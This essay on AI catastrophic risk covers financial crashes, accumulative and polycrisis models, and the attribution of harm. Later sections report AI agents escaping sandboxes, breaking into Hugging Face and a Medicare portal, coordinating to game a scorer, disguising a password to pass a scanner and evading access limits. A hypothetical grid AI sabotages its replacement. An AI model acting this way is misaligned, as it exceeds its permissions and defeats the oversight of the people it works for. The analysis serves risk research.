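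The stock market had a partial test in one week of November 2026, when companies on the Nasdaq exchange lost more than $4 trillion in market value before prices partly recovered. Some hedge funds worsened the fall by selling to reduce their debts, but the Bank found that the effects on other markets were limited.

Danielsson argues that a fall in share prices wouldn't be enough to cause a financial crisis. Shareholders can lose everything without owing anyone money, and useful inventions survive the companies that paid for them. The greater danger is bank lending to AI companies through arrangements that supervisors can't easily see, because banks that lose money cut their lending to everyone else.

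The last two big American crashes support this. The Nasdaq index fell by 78% between 2000 and 2002, but shareholders took most of the losses and unemployment peaked at only 6.3%. In the 2008 crash, the losses were on mortgage debt owned by banks around the world, and unemployment reached 10%. Early estimates of those losses were far too low. In July 2007 Ben Bernanke, then head of the US Federal Reserve, cited estimates of $50–100 billion for risky mortgages. The International Monetary Fund later put worldwide losses from the crisis at about $3.4 trillion.

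The Bank says the UK financial system has been resilient so far. Its warning is a good reason to find out who would bear the losses, but it isn't a prediction of a crash.

### What central banks can do

A central bank can create money, so it can't run out of its own currency. It can lend to a bank that is sound but short of cash, and it can buy bonds when investors are rushing to sell, as the Bank of England did in 2022. Governments can also guarantee deposits, so that customers have no reason to withdraw their money in a panic.

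This has limits, because creating money can't make a bad investment good, and creating too much causes inflation. Governments may also be less able to help than in 2008, because public debt has risen. A cyberattack on payment systems during a crisis could stop emergency loans from reaching the banks that need them. Danielsson points out that an attacker can see when markets are under stress and wait until then to strike.

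AI makes the speed of financial crises a bigger problem. In 2008, officials could arrange a rescue over a weekend, but that would be too slow for a crisis that lasted an hour. Danielsson and Uthemann therefore suggest emergency lending that starts automatically. This might prevent some runs as well as stop them, because an AI system has more reason to join a run if it predicts that help will come too late. But banks would take more risks if they knew exactly when help would arrive, and their AI systems could become very good at exploiting the rules.

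### Could a crash be existential?

Even the Great Depression, the worst financial disaster of modern times, was far from existential. In the United States it compares with 2008 as follows:

| | Great Depression | 2008 crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in output | about 26% | about 4% |
| Peak unemployment | about 25% | 10% |
| Year output regained its earlier level | 1936 | 2011 |

The Depression was so deep partly because the Federal Reserve let thousands of banks fail and the money supply shrank by about a third. American share prices fell by 86% and didn't regain their 1929 peak until 1954. Yet José Tapia Granados and Ana Diez Roux found that American life expectancy rose by about six years between 1929 and 1932. Suicides increased, but deaths from most other major causes fell.

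A crash leaves farms, power stations and knowledge intact. It mostly destroys claims on other people's money, and governments can rewrite those. They can close the banks for a week, as the United States did in March 1933, or cancel debts and issue a new currency. The New York Stock Exchange closed for about four months in 1914, and the economy carried on without it. Governments can't undo physical damage, such as a burnt-out transformer, by decree.

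Large numbers of people could still die if payments stopped altogether and shops couldn't buy food. But governments could ration food or let people buy on credit while engineers repaired the payment system. A collapse would be permanent only if something other than the financial crash, such as a long power failure, kept preventing recovery.

### When a crash makes other dangers worse

A crash matters more as a risk factor than as an existential risk in itself. In Germany, the Nazi party's share of the vote rose from 2.6% in 1928 to 37% in July 1932, as mass unemployment discredited the existing parties. The Depression wasn't the only cause, and American voters responded to it by electing Franklin Roosevelt. But Manuel Funke, Moritz Schularick and Christoph Trebesch studied more than 800 elections in 20 democracies since 1870 and found that far-right parties' vote share rose by about 30% on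 average after a financial crisis (from 10% to 13%, say). Most of the political effects faded within ten years.

Ten years could be long enough to matter if AI made it possible to lock in a dictatorship during that time. A crash would be most dangerous in a country whose leader was already weakening the courts and could use the emergency to demand more power. It would also be worse just before a pandemic or a major cyberattack, which would require the government to borrow heavily.

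A crash in AI investment would slow the development of the technology behind many of these dangers, which could give governments more time to prepare. But AI companies short of money might cut safety spending first, or accept a rescue from a government that wanted control of their models.

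## Could several lesser harms add up to collapse?

Like a financial crash, other harms could make further dangers worse, and several harms that society could survive one at a time might together add up to a catastrophe. The case that they could add up to a permanent collapse is much weaker, because it rests on thought experiments that mostly leave out what people would do to repair the damage.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

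The classic stories about AI and extinction involve a single, extremely capable system. In the best known, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised, somebody tells such a system to make as many paperclips as possible. It stops people from switching it off so that it can keep making paperclips, and it takes the resources they need to live. Each computer it acquires makes it better at acquiring more.

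The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this kind of danger decisive. She contrasts it with accumulative risk, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse it can't recover from. The disruptions come from many ordinary AI systems. Each system damages only a few parts of society, but the damage spreads where those parts depend on each other. Society may partly recover along the way. She compares the process to greenhouse gases building up, where no single emission matters much.

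Kasirzadeh quotes Toby Ord as a defender of the decisive view because Ord defines an existential catastrophe as "a single decisive event" and excludes combinations of events that are bad only in total. The disagreement is partly about words, since Ord could accept every step of an accumulative story, call the early harms risk factors, and use "catastrophe" only for the moment when recovery becomes impossible.

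There might be no such moment, however. Under one definition that Greaves considers, an existential catastrophe has happened between two dates if the expected value of humanity's future, calculated from the objective chances at each date, has fallen by a large fraction. A slow decline could meet that definition even if nobody could say which event was decisive.

Other researchers have taken up the distinction. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists five accumulative risks: erosion of shared knowledge, concentration of power, mass unemployment, lock-in of particular values, and enfeeblement, in which people lose abilities because machines do everything for them. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) applies the idea to everyday conversations with chatbots. It argues that slow harms get less attention than sudden disasters because they are harder to picture.

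### The "perfect storm" of 2040

Kasirzadeh illustrates accumulative risk with a thought experiment set in 2040, when AI assistants and networked household devices are everywhere. Five kinds of harm have been building up:

1. Fake recordings and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. People who have fallen for one manipulation are easier to manipulate again.
2. Criminals have taken over household devices and use them to attack power grids and communications. Small laboratories use AI to design deadlier pathogens, and people can't tell whether a message really comes from a friend.
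3. Democratic governments now watch their citizens almost as closely as authoritarian ones do. Trust has fallen, and people censor themselves even when nobody is listening.
4. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. The richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth, and the world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc.
5. Constant monitoring and discriminatory profiling have worn away people's rights to privacy and free speech.

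Society is still functioning at this point. The collapse begins when an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts crash financial markets that were already unstable, and people protest and riot. After years of disinformation, the public is too divided to help restore order. Previously minor faults in AI systems get worse and disrupt hospitals and communications. Governments are too busy with their own emergencies to organise a joint response.

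War comes only at the end of Kasirzadeh's scenario, when regional conflicts grow into larger wars and desperate governments and armed groups may use AI weapons without legal limits. At that point, recovery is extremely difficult and irreversible collapse is a real possibility.

### Would the collapse be permanent without the war?

Several lesser harms probably couldn't add up to collapse. Without the war, the scenario is a very long blackout, a financial crash and widespread unrest at the same time. Together they would be worse than any one alone, because they would remove help that a recovery normally relies on, such as repair crews from neighbouring countries. If the three continents were Asia, Europe and North America, the blackout would also stop many of the factories that make large transformers. Repairs might then take years instead of months, and an enormous number of people could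 die. But people on the other continents would still have electricity, farms and universities, and Kasirzadeh doesn't explain why every attempt to rebuild would fail.

Two of the harms in her list look more likely than the blackout to cause a permanent loss. An epidemic caused by the engineered pathogens, which play no part in the final sequence, could reach the continents that still had power. Surveillance could lead to permanent disempowerment instead of collapse. A government that already watched everyone might suspend elections during the emergency and never resume them, even after power returned.

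Kasirzadeh also mentions a weaker version of her hypothesis, in which the harms add up to a catastrophe that need not be existential. Her scenario supports that version much better.

### The polycrisis model

A polycrisis is a set of crises that make each other worse. The philosopher Adam Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, divides the argument into three claims, which makes it easier to see where it is weak:

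- **Harms:** AI causes several distinct kinds of harm, such as cyberattacks, disinformation, accidents and unemployment.
- **Interaction:** Together, these do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone.
- **Catastrophe:** The total is large enough to be an existential catastrophe, or to cause one.

Bales assumes, without arguing for it, that over the coming decades power stays divided among many people, companies and governments, that change is fast but not too fast for people to respond with the help of AI tools, and that no AI system pursues a goal without limit, as the paperclip maker does. These assumptions rule out the decisive stories, so he asks what could go badly wrong in a world that still looks fairly familiar. If AI progress becomes too fast for people to follow, his argument covers only the period before then, though he thinks even a short period could matter.

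He says he aims to show that the model is plausible enough to deserve more study, not that a polycrisis is likely. He compares his approach to NASA's when it works out how a space mission could fail without claiming that it will. For the same reason, he mostly leaves out AI's benefits, such as better defences against cyberattacks. This is a sensible way to look for dangers, but the result can't serve as a forecast.

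The first claim is the easiest to accept, although the harms are at very different stages. AI already helps people carry out cyberattacks, but there is little sign so far that it has changed an election result or caused mass unemployment.

### How one harm makes another worse

Distrust of official information would do little damage on a normal day but could do a lot during a blackout. Suppose the power fails in a city of 100,000 people, the water pumps stop, and dirty water gets into the pipes. Officials tell everyone to boil their water. If 95% do, 5,000 people drink it untreated. If 1% of those fall seriously ill, there are 50 cases.

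Now suppose years of fake announcements have taught people to ignore official warnings, and only 60% boil their water. Then 40,000 people drink it untreated and 400 fall seriously ill. The blackout alone would have caused 50 cases, and distrust alone would have caused none, because the water would have been clean. Together they cause eight times as many cases as the two would have caused separately. The numbers are invented to illustrate the second claim.

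Distrust could also make the blackout longer. When engineers restore power, they often ask people to leave heaters and other large appliances off, because turning them all on at once can overload the lines. If enough people ignore the request, the power may fail again, giving people another reason to distrust officials.

Harms that happen at the same time don't necessarily make each other worse. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that the expected total loss is always the sum of the expected losses from each harm, whether or not the harms tend to coincide:

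E[L₁ + L₂] = E[L₁] + E[L₂]

For example, suppose that a blackout and a wave of false emergency messages each have a 10% chance of happening in a given year. If they are independent, both happen in 1% of years. If the same faulty AI model causes both, they might always happen together, in 10% of years. Either way, the average is 0.2 harms a year. The average damage rises only if one harm makes the other more likely or more severe, as distrust does in the water example. So evidence that two harms often coincide doesn't establish the second claim. Harms that often coincide would still be worrying, because a catastrophe depends on the worst years, not the average.

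Bales bases his case for interaction on a more general mechanism, in which some harms weaken society's ability to deal with all the others. He describes four ways this could happen:

- Rising inequality leaves many ambitious people unable to join the elite, so they try to overthrow it, with support from others who are losing out. The conflict weakens the state. He takes this idea from the work of Peter Turchin and of Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson.
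- Repeated emergencies use up money, staff and patience. Covid-19 left British hospitals with little spare capacity at its worst, and people who live through one disaster after another may stop trying to prepare for the next.
- Rich people can protect themselves from many of the harms, for example by using a private hospital when the public one shuts down. The people with the most power to fix a problem may then have the least reason to.
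- Disinformation and rapid change make it hard for people to agree on what is wrong.

These are all believable, but emergencies can also make a society better at responding. Bales accepts in a footnote that interaction can reduce harm, since a dramatic AI accident might lead to regulation that prevents other accidents. He sets such cases aside because he is looking for ways things could go wrong, but any estimate of whether the combined harm would exceed the sum of the separate harms would have to include them.

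### From polycrisis to permanent loss

Bales describes three main routes from a polycrisis to an existential catastrophe, and none of them needs a war.

A small group with the best AI, surveillance and automated armed forces might gain extreme power while everyone else is too divided to stop it. Or people might lose control without anyone seizing it, much as in gradual disempowerment. Many of the AI systems making decisions would be optimizing for crude targets such as economic output, and a weakened society would struggle to regain control of those decisions.

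The remaining route is a takeover by AI systems, which would be easier in a society that was already in disorder and had given them a lot of power. Bales mentions one explanation of why the Spanish conquered much of South America more easily than North America: power there was concentrated, so a single strike could win them a great deal of it.

The first two routes are versions of dangers that exist without a polycrisis, so the model mainly gives a reason to think they are more likely. A polycrisis is therefore more a risk factor for permanent disempowerment than a separate way for humanity to end.

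A society too disorganised to solve its problems also fits a little awkwardly with a regime organised enough to control everyone indefinitely. Bales suggests that some countries could become weak while others became strong, or that a weak state could fall to a coup and then become strong. Both are possible, and the Nazis took power during a depression. But a dictator who took over after years of blackouts and unrest would inherit broken data centres, unpaid engineers and an unreliable army, which would make it harder to build a regime that could never fall.

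### Civilisations have collapsed before

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without causing human extinction or a permanent loss. In Greece, for example, the palaces fell around 1200 BC and people stopped writing for about four centuries, until they adapted the Phoenician alphabet.

Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected than any past civilisation, so a failure in one place can quickly become global, as Covid-19 showed. This answers part of the objection, because the Greeks could learn from neighbours who still had writing, whereas after a global collapse nobody would have neighbours in better shape. But connections also spread help. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and countries were vaccinating people before the end of that year. More importantly, her reply shows why a modern collapse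 could be larger than earlier ones, but she would need a separate argument to show that it would be permanent.

### Would people let it happen?

A harm can cause more harm (positive feedback) or cause a reaction that reduces it (negative feedback). Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that Kasirzadeh's scenario and *Gradual Disempowerment* include only positive feedback. In both, he says, society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition.

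He thinks history makes this unlikely. English textile workers known as the Luddites smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 and demanded limits on the use of AI. Many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled, which may make it easier for them to organise. Countries would also respond differently, which makes a uniform global decline less plausible. The European Union, for instance, has stronger protections for workers than the United States, so the same technology might cause much less unrest there.

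Jedlička adds that people may react to powerful AI before it exists. If enough of them expect it to take their jobs or threaten their lives, their reaction could change how companies develop it, or stop them from developing it. He calls such an upheaval a "social singularity", by analogy with the technological singularity, a hypothetical point at which AI progress transforms the world.

The criticism is slightly too strong. Kasirzadeh does say that citizens resist surveillance, although this only leads governments to watch them more closely. She also allows for partial recoveries, and asks in a footnote when negative feedback would no longer contain the damage. But none of this changes the course of her 2040 scenario. Jobs disappear for more than a decade, and political constraints and corporate resistance defeat the main remedy, a universal basic income. It is hard to believe that this would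 happen in every democracy at once. Jedlička points to early resistance, such as hunger strikes and attempts to sabotage AI models by corrupting their training data, although he accepts that the protests are still too small to stop the spread of AI.

Still, resistance can fail. The British government sent soldiers against the Luddites, and factories kept using the machines. Jedlička accepts that a failed revolt can strengthen the people in power, and that conflict over AI could become violent, which would be a further harm. He also warns about survivorship bias, because past societies that corrected their mistakes never had to do so alongside AI more capable than they were. He doesn't rule out gradual disempowerment either. His argument suggests that society is less likely to collapse without a struggle, but it doesn't show that the struggle would end well.

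### How to tell accumulation from recovery

Kasirzadeh also discusses the objection that the accumulative model is too complex and unpredictable to be useful. She replies that the world is complex, so a simple story like the one about paperclips leaves out too much. She wants researchers to monitor how harms combine and to simulate them on computers, so they can spot dangerous thresholds in advance.

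This is a reasonable plan for research, but a realistic model can still be impossible to test. If a bad year counts as accumulation and a good year counts as a partial recovery, no outcome could count against the model. Kasirzadeh doesn't say where the critical threshold lies or which signals would show that it was close.

A simple calculation suggests what to look for. Suppose AI causes 5 units of new damage to society each year, people repair a fixed share r of the existing damage each year, and society collapses if the damage reaches 100. After t years, the damage is

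D = (5/r) × (1 − (1 − r)^t)

If people repair 10% of the damage each year, it levels off at 50 and society survives. If they repair only 4%, the damage rises toward 125 and passes 100 after about 40 years.

| Years | Damage if people repair 10% a year | Damage if people repair 4% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 23 |
| 10 | 33 | 42 |
| 20 | 44 | 70 |
| 40 | 49 | 101 |

A sudden shock could bring the collapse forward. If a cyberattack did 40 units of damage at once, the first society would survive it at any time, but the second would collapse if the attack came after about year 16. Most of the interactions that worry Bales would lower r in this calculation.

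After five years the two societies look almost the same, so the amount of damage is a poor guide to which path a society is on. The speed of repair is a better one. At 10% a year, people repair half of the damage in about 7 years, while at 4% it takes them about 17. In 2009, Marten Scheffer and colleagues described a similar pattern in ecosystems and some other systems, which often recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point. Societies are harder to measure than ecosystems, and their repair rate can change suddenly if voters elect a better government, so a slowdown would be a warning sign but wouldn't prove that collapse was coming.

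Researchers could measure how long it takes to restore power after outages of similar size, and what share of people follow an official evacuation order or a notice to boil water. They could also check whether trust returns after a scandal, and whether people who lose their jobs to AI find comparable ones. If recovery became slower in most of these areas, in many countries, for a decade or more, that would be good evidence that harms were accumulating. The evidence would be stronger if researchers could show that trouble in one area was delaying repairs in another. If harms were usually followed by new safeguards and a return to normal, that would support the sceptics.

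*Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) looks for measurable indicators of how AI companies affect society's ability to cope with harm from AI agents. It treats the wide reach of a company's products as a source of vulnerability, because more people are exposed if something goes wrong. Diversity is also worth measuring. An expert on food and water security told Schön and colleagues that farming becomes less resilient when it relies too heavily on any one technique, and that a variety of crops and tools protects it.

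The few available cases look more like recovery. Spain and Portugal, for example, had their power back within 16 hours after the April 2025 blackout. But one quick repair can't show whether repairs are getting slower. That would take many years of comparable records.

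## When is the harm due to misaligned AI, and when is it not?

Knowing what caused a failure helps people repair it quickly. The same damage can come from a criminal using an AI system, an AI system pursuing an aim nobody wanted, an ordinary mistake, or thousands of systems that all work properly. In 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) broke into other organisations' computers and weakened the company's safety monitoring. Much of this was deliberate in the limited sense that the agents broke rules to finish tasks people had given them. There is no good evidence that they had long-term plans of their own.

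### One blackout, four causes

Suppose a grid company uses an AI system to balance supply and demand for a region of five million people. At 11 p.m. on a very hot night, a main transmission line overloads and disconnects. The failure cascades through other lines, and within a minute the whole region is dark. This could have started in at least four ways:

- **Misuse:** A criminal gang uses AI to break into the company's control system, overloads the line and demands a ransom.
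- **Misalignment:** The company plans to replace its AI system next week. In training, the system came to pursue low running costs as an aim in its own right, and it expects its replacement to spend more. It overloads the line while the replacement is on trial, so that managers will blame the replacement and cancel the switch.
- **Accident:** The system has no such plan. It sends as much cheap power as it can down the line, which was safe in every summer in its training data. Tonight is hotter than any of them, and hot lines can carry less.
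- **Structural harm:** The grid company's system makes no error. But 800,000 people in the region have told an AI assistant to charge their electric car as cheaply as possible, and all the assistants start at 11 p.m., when the night rate begins.

Invented numbers show how the last case could happen. If each car draws 7 kilowatts, together they draw 5.6 gigawatts (GW). Everything else in the region needs 6 GW, so total demand is 11.6 GW, but the grid can supply only 10 GW. Each car needs only three hours of charging. If the cars took turns over the seven hours until 6 a.m., they would add 2.4 GW on average, and the grid could supply the total of 8.4 GW. Each assistant did what its owner wanted, and reprogramming any one of them would not have prevented the overload.

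The accident would also count as misalignment in the broad sense, but not in Shah and colleagues' narrower sense, which requires the system to cause the harm knowingly. Neither sense requires malice. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that words such as "desire" and "resentment" make the danger seem to depend on human-like hostility, when the useful questions are what the system is pursuing and what it can do.

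### What can "intentional" mean for an AI system?

Philosophers use "intentionality" for the way a thought can be about something, as a belief can be about the weather. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) distinguishes this from derived intentionality, which a thing has only because people interpret it as being about something. A road sign, for example, means "stop" only because drivers read it that way. The paper also holds that causing something to happen is not enough for moral responsibility, and that the agent must also act for reasons, have commitments and be able to recognise its actions as its own.

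The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod argues that a language model's words refer to things, because the model produces them using a mapping between its internal states and the world. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that even if he is right, this doesn't show that the model does the mapping intentionally. The paper finds no strong evidence that AI systems have the intentions people sometimes attribute to them.

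These are good reasons not to treat an AI system as a guilty person, but preventing harm requires only a less demanding definition of intention. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), by Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues, defines intention by the reasons for an action. Roughly, a system intends an outcome if it would have had no reason to act as it did had that outcome been certain anyway.

In the misalignment case, if the line had been certain to overload anyway, the system would have left it alone. It therefore intended the overload, as a means of getting the replacement cancelled. In the accident, the overload was a side effect that played no part in the system's choice, so the system would have sent the same cheap power either way.

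This test does not depend on whether the system feels anything. It does assume that the system has a model of cause and effect and uses it nearly optimally in a wide range of situations. According to the paper, it is unclear how far this is true of language models. Investigators also can't rerun a real blackout with one fact changed, so they would have to test the system in simulations and hope that it behaved there as it does in reality.

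*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) also infers intention from behaviour and a model of what the agent knows. A simple measure of this kind compares the probability of an outcome after the agent acted with the lowest and highest probabilities it could have brought about. Suppose the grid system could have set the chance of a blackout anywhere between 1% and 80%, and its actions made it 3%. That is (3 − 1)/(80 − 1), or about 2.5%, of the way towards the most dangerous option, which looks like carelessness. If its actions had made the chance 75%, it would have gone 94% of the way. That would be suspicious, but not conclusive, since the system could also have caused this by pursuing some other goal with no regard for the grid.

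### The power-seeking argument

Why would an AI system ever cause a blackout on purpose? The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith gives the most careful version of the usual answer in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), which is that power is useful for almost any aim. His argument concerns systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what they would gain from power over people. It has six premises. All of them are about what will happen by 2070, and each assumes the ones before it:

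1. It will become possible and affordable to build such systems.
2. There will be strong incentives to build and use them.
3. It will be much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that would, but that look attractive enough to use.
4. Some of the systems in use will seek power in unintended ways and do enormous harm, for example more than $1 trillion of damage.
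5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered.
6. That will be an existential catastrophe.

The system in the example can keep costs low only while it runs the grid, so staying in charge is useful to it, even though its aim seems to have nothing to do with gaining power. Systems with very different final aims would find the same means useful, which researchers call instrumental convergence. Access to computer networks would let a system gather information and keep copies of itself where its operators couldn't delete them. Money would buy computing power and human labour. Political influence could let it block a law that restricted it. A system that aimed to cure cancer could use all of these, and so could one that aimed to sell as many advertisements as possible.

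This incentive can be much stronger for long tasks than for short ones. Suppose there is a 10% chance each month that somebody will switch a system off. If its task takes a year, its chance of finishing is 0.9^12, or 28%. If it could reduce the monthly chance of being switched off to 1%, for instance by making itself harder to replace, its chance of finishing would rise to 89%. For a task that takes an hour, the same reduction would raise the chance of finishing by only about 0.01 percentage points.

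Carlsmith thinks power-seeking would make AI different from other dangerous technology. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it doesn't try to spread or work out how to defeat the people containing it. Engineers could prevent a repeat of the accidental blackout by adding data on hotter weather. If they discovered the misaligned system's plan but left it in control, it might look for another way to achieve its goal without their noticing.

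The calculation also suggests the objection that most AI systems do short tasks and so have little use for power. This is a good reason not to worry much about a chatbot that answers one question at a time, but it will become weaker as companies sell agents that work on one project for weeks.

Another objection is that people design AI and can choose what it is like. Some writers compare humanity's position to that of chimpanzees, whose fate now depends on a more intelligent species. Carlsmith finds the comparison suggestive but far from conclusive. Chimpanzees are more intelligent than mice, yet they never controlled what happened to mice. Developers also control much of how they build AI, whereas chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution. Developers have a strong commercial reason, too, not to sell a system that sabotages its customers. The third premise is a partial answer, because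 a company may sell a dangerous system that behaves well in every test the company thinks of.

The fifth premise looks like the weakest. A system would have to defeat people who had already seen $1 trillion of damage and had strong reason to respond, probably with the help of other AI systems. Carlsmith doesn't assume that one system dominates the world or that AI improves extremely quickly, so people might have time to correct their mistakes. But they might waste that time if they had come to rely on the systems they needed to remove.

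Until recently, there was also very little evidence that misaligned AI systems seek power. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), by Rose Hadshar, found many cases of AI systems exploiting flaws in their goals, but no public example of a misaligned system seeking power.

### How ordinary tasks go wrong

A goal is badly specified when the score a system tries to raise leaves out something people care about. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a boat-racing game from about a decade ago in which an AI player learned to hit the same targets repeatedly for points instead of finishing the race. Developers call this reward hacking.

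The accidental blackout could have a similar cause. Suppose running the line near its limit saves $20,000 of fuel a night but has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a blackout that costs $1 billion. The expected loss is $100,000 a night, five times the saving. If the company scores the system only on fuel costs, the system will take the risk every night and score very well until there is a blackout.

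Much less was at stake in a case from August 2026. According to ASD (2026), Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, a user asked an AI assistant to reserve gym classes. The assistant altered the booking system to book earlier than the rules allowed, and removed another customer from a waiting list. It couldn't undo this afterwards. The user got the classes, but had never approved the method.

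An AI system can make mistakes in unfamiliar conditions even if its goal is right. A system that runs a power grid might weigh the harm of blackouts correctly but still wrongly classify a power line as safe because the night is hotter than any in its data. A human operator might make the same error, but is more likely to notice that the weather is unusual and ask for help.

Agents can also persist for too long. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company built to work alone for long periods. Staff told the model to post the results of an experiment only on Slack, the company's internal chat service. The experiment was a public contest in training small language models, and its instructions were to post results on the website GitHub. The model followed those instructions instead and spent an hour getting around the restrictions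 that blocked outside access. Earlier models had met the same obstacle and given up.

In another test, the same model tried to get other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a security scanner blocked it, the model disguised a password to get past the scanner and told the user that it was doing so.

This may have been partly an accident. The model had received conflicting instructions in the contest, and OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long tasks. Training them to remember better kept them aligned for longer, which suggests that forgetting caused some of the trouble. But forgetting an instruction doesn't explain disguising a password. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems* that OpenAI had trained the model to keep working without giving up, and that the model did this even when it reached the limits on its access.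 Both explanations may be partly right, since a model that forgets its restrictions but remembers its goal will try to get past every obstacle.

Scientific American reports on tests in which the UK's AI Security Institute gave agents internet access and switched off their safety filters. In some runs, the agents went beyond their instructions even though they could have completed the task as intended, so task difficulty doesn't fully explain this behavior. Some of the prompts contained errors, so the testers were partly at fault.

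### Harm from systems that do their jobs

Paul Christiano's 2019 essay *What Failure Looks Like* describes two ways AI could go badly wrong without a sudden attack by a single system.

In one scenario, people use AI to pursue whatever they can easily measure. A police force can count reported crimes more easily than all crimes, and a company can measure its profit more easily than its value to society. As AI gets better at improving the numbers, the numbers become a worse measure of what people wanted. Reported crime might fall, for example, because fewer victims come forward. People could correct this at first, but it would get harder as the systems came to understand the world better than people do. This resembles gradual disempowerment, and it could happen even if every system involved hit its targets.

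In the other scenario, training accidentally produces some systems that aim to gain influence. Behaving well helps such systems do this, because people give more responsibility to systems that behave well. They might therefore be helpful for years, until a crisis such as a natural disaster or a cyberattack gave them little reason to continue. Many could then fail at once, and people might be unable to recover control.

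In Christiano's second story, a good record is weak evidence of good aims. The grid company's system would have balanced the grid well for years whether misalignment or an accident caused the failure. But Christiano says little about how likely training is to produce influence-seeking systems, and because they would be invisible until the crisis, the story would also fit a world without them.

Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell take a different approach in *TASRA* (2023). They classify large-scale harm by who built the AI and what those people knew or wanted, instead of by what the AI was aiming at. Their six types are:

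- **Diffusion of responsibility:** Many people build the AI systems involved, and nobody in particular is accountable for the result.
- **Bigger than expected:** A system that its makers thought would have little impact has a large and harmful one.
- **Worse than expected:** A system that its makers meant to have a large, good impact turns out to be harmful.
- **Wilful indifference:** The makers know about the harm and allow it as a side effect of, for example, making money.
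- **Criminal weaponisation:** Criminals use AI to do harm.
- **State weaponisation:** A government does.

The electric cars and Critch's production web fit the first type, and the gang fits the fifth. But the classification has no separate type for an AI system with harmful aims of its own. If the grid company had good reason to trust its system, both the misalignment case and the accident would count as "worse than expected". If the company had ignored warnings, either could count as "wilful indifference".

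This helps decide who is responsible, because a court can usually learn more about what a company's managers knew from its emails than about an AI system's aims. It is less useful to engineers, who would have to fix the two cases in completely different ways.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested several models on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. It ran the agents on virtual computers that it had tried to isolate from each other and from the internet. The agents got onto the internet anyway and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, where they obtained a limited amount of private data. They later gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

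METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the main outside account. Two investigators from METR, which evaluates AI systems, worked on it with Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Greenblatt (2026) summarises their findings. Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased model.

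The agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it. Within four hours, they had found a way to get the answer to any exercise, but they had read a paper about ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would reject answers they got by cheating. OpenAI says that its own version of the scorer didn't check for this, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

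There is a strong case that the attack was intentional. The agents divided up and coordinated the work over several days. Some recognised that Hugging Face had nothing to do with their task, and one wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" before going along with it. That makes it misalignment even in the narrow sense. Breaking in was a means to an end by the test in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, because most of the agents would have had no reason to do it if they had already known how the scorer worked.

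Some agents stopped working on their own exercises and instead collected passwords and access that might be useful to the group. This part of the incident best fits Carlsmith's argument, because agents with a trivial final aim still found it useful to gain control of other people's computers.

Several facts support a more innocent reading:

- No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the board came from this group. The agents were trying to pass a test that may have been impossible to pass honestly.
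- Earlier training had rewarded similar cheating.
- OpenAI had not applied the safeguards it uses for its products. In later tests, ChatGPT's usual instructions and controls made agents more than 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure.
- Some agents refused to take part. One called the activity "clearly unethical".
- The agents rarely seemed to want to deceive people. They tried to hide their cheating mainly from the scorer.

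The last of these points is less certain than the others. Readers discussing *Brief independent investigation* on the forum LessWrong objected that the investigation covered only one week and that the investigators couldn't question the main model involved. The investigators had so little time that they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 models to read the logs, although one of these models had taken part in the attack. In one case, the model reading the logs failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. The investigators reported this failure, but they may have missed similar ones.

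People also had chances to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June and the staff on duty decided the tests didn't need to stop. In late May, a separate team at OpenAI had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet.

The agents seem to have deliberately cheated on a task people had set them. This is misalignment, and it shows that the mechanism behind Carlsmith's fourth premise can work on a small scale. But nothing suggests that the agents planned to keep power after the test, and the fifth premise requires far more than this.

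### The Medicare portal

A breach in Australia a month earlier did less damage but may be more revealing, because nobody had asked the agent to hack anything. OpenAI's researchers had told it to look into spending on medicines, as Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events of 19 June and afterwards from documents the government gave to parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get unpublished data from a national health institute. It then broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public files.

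OpenAI found the breach only in August, when it reviewed old records of its agents' activity. On 10 September it emailed an inbox where the public can report security problems, and nobody at the government agency read the message until the next day. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email.

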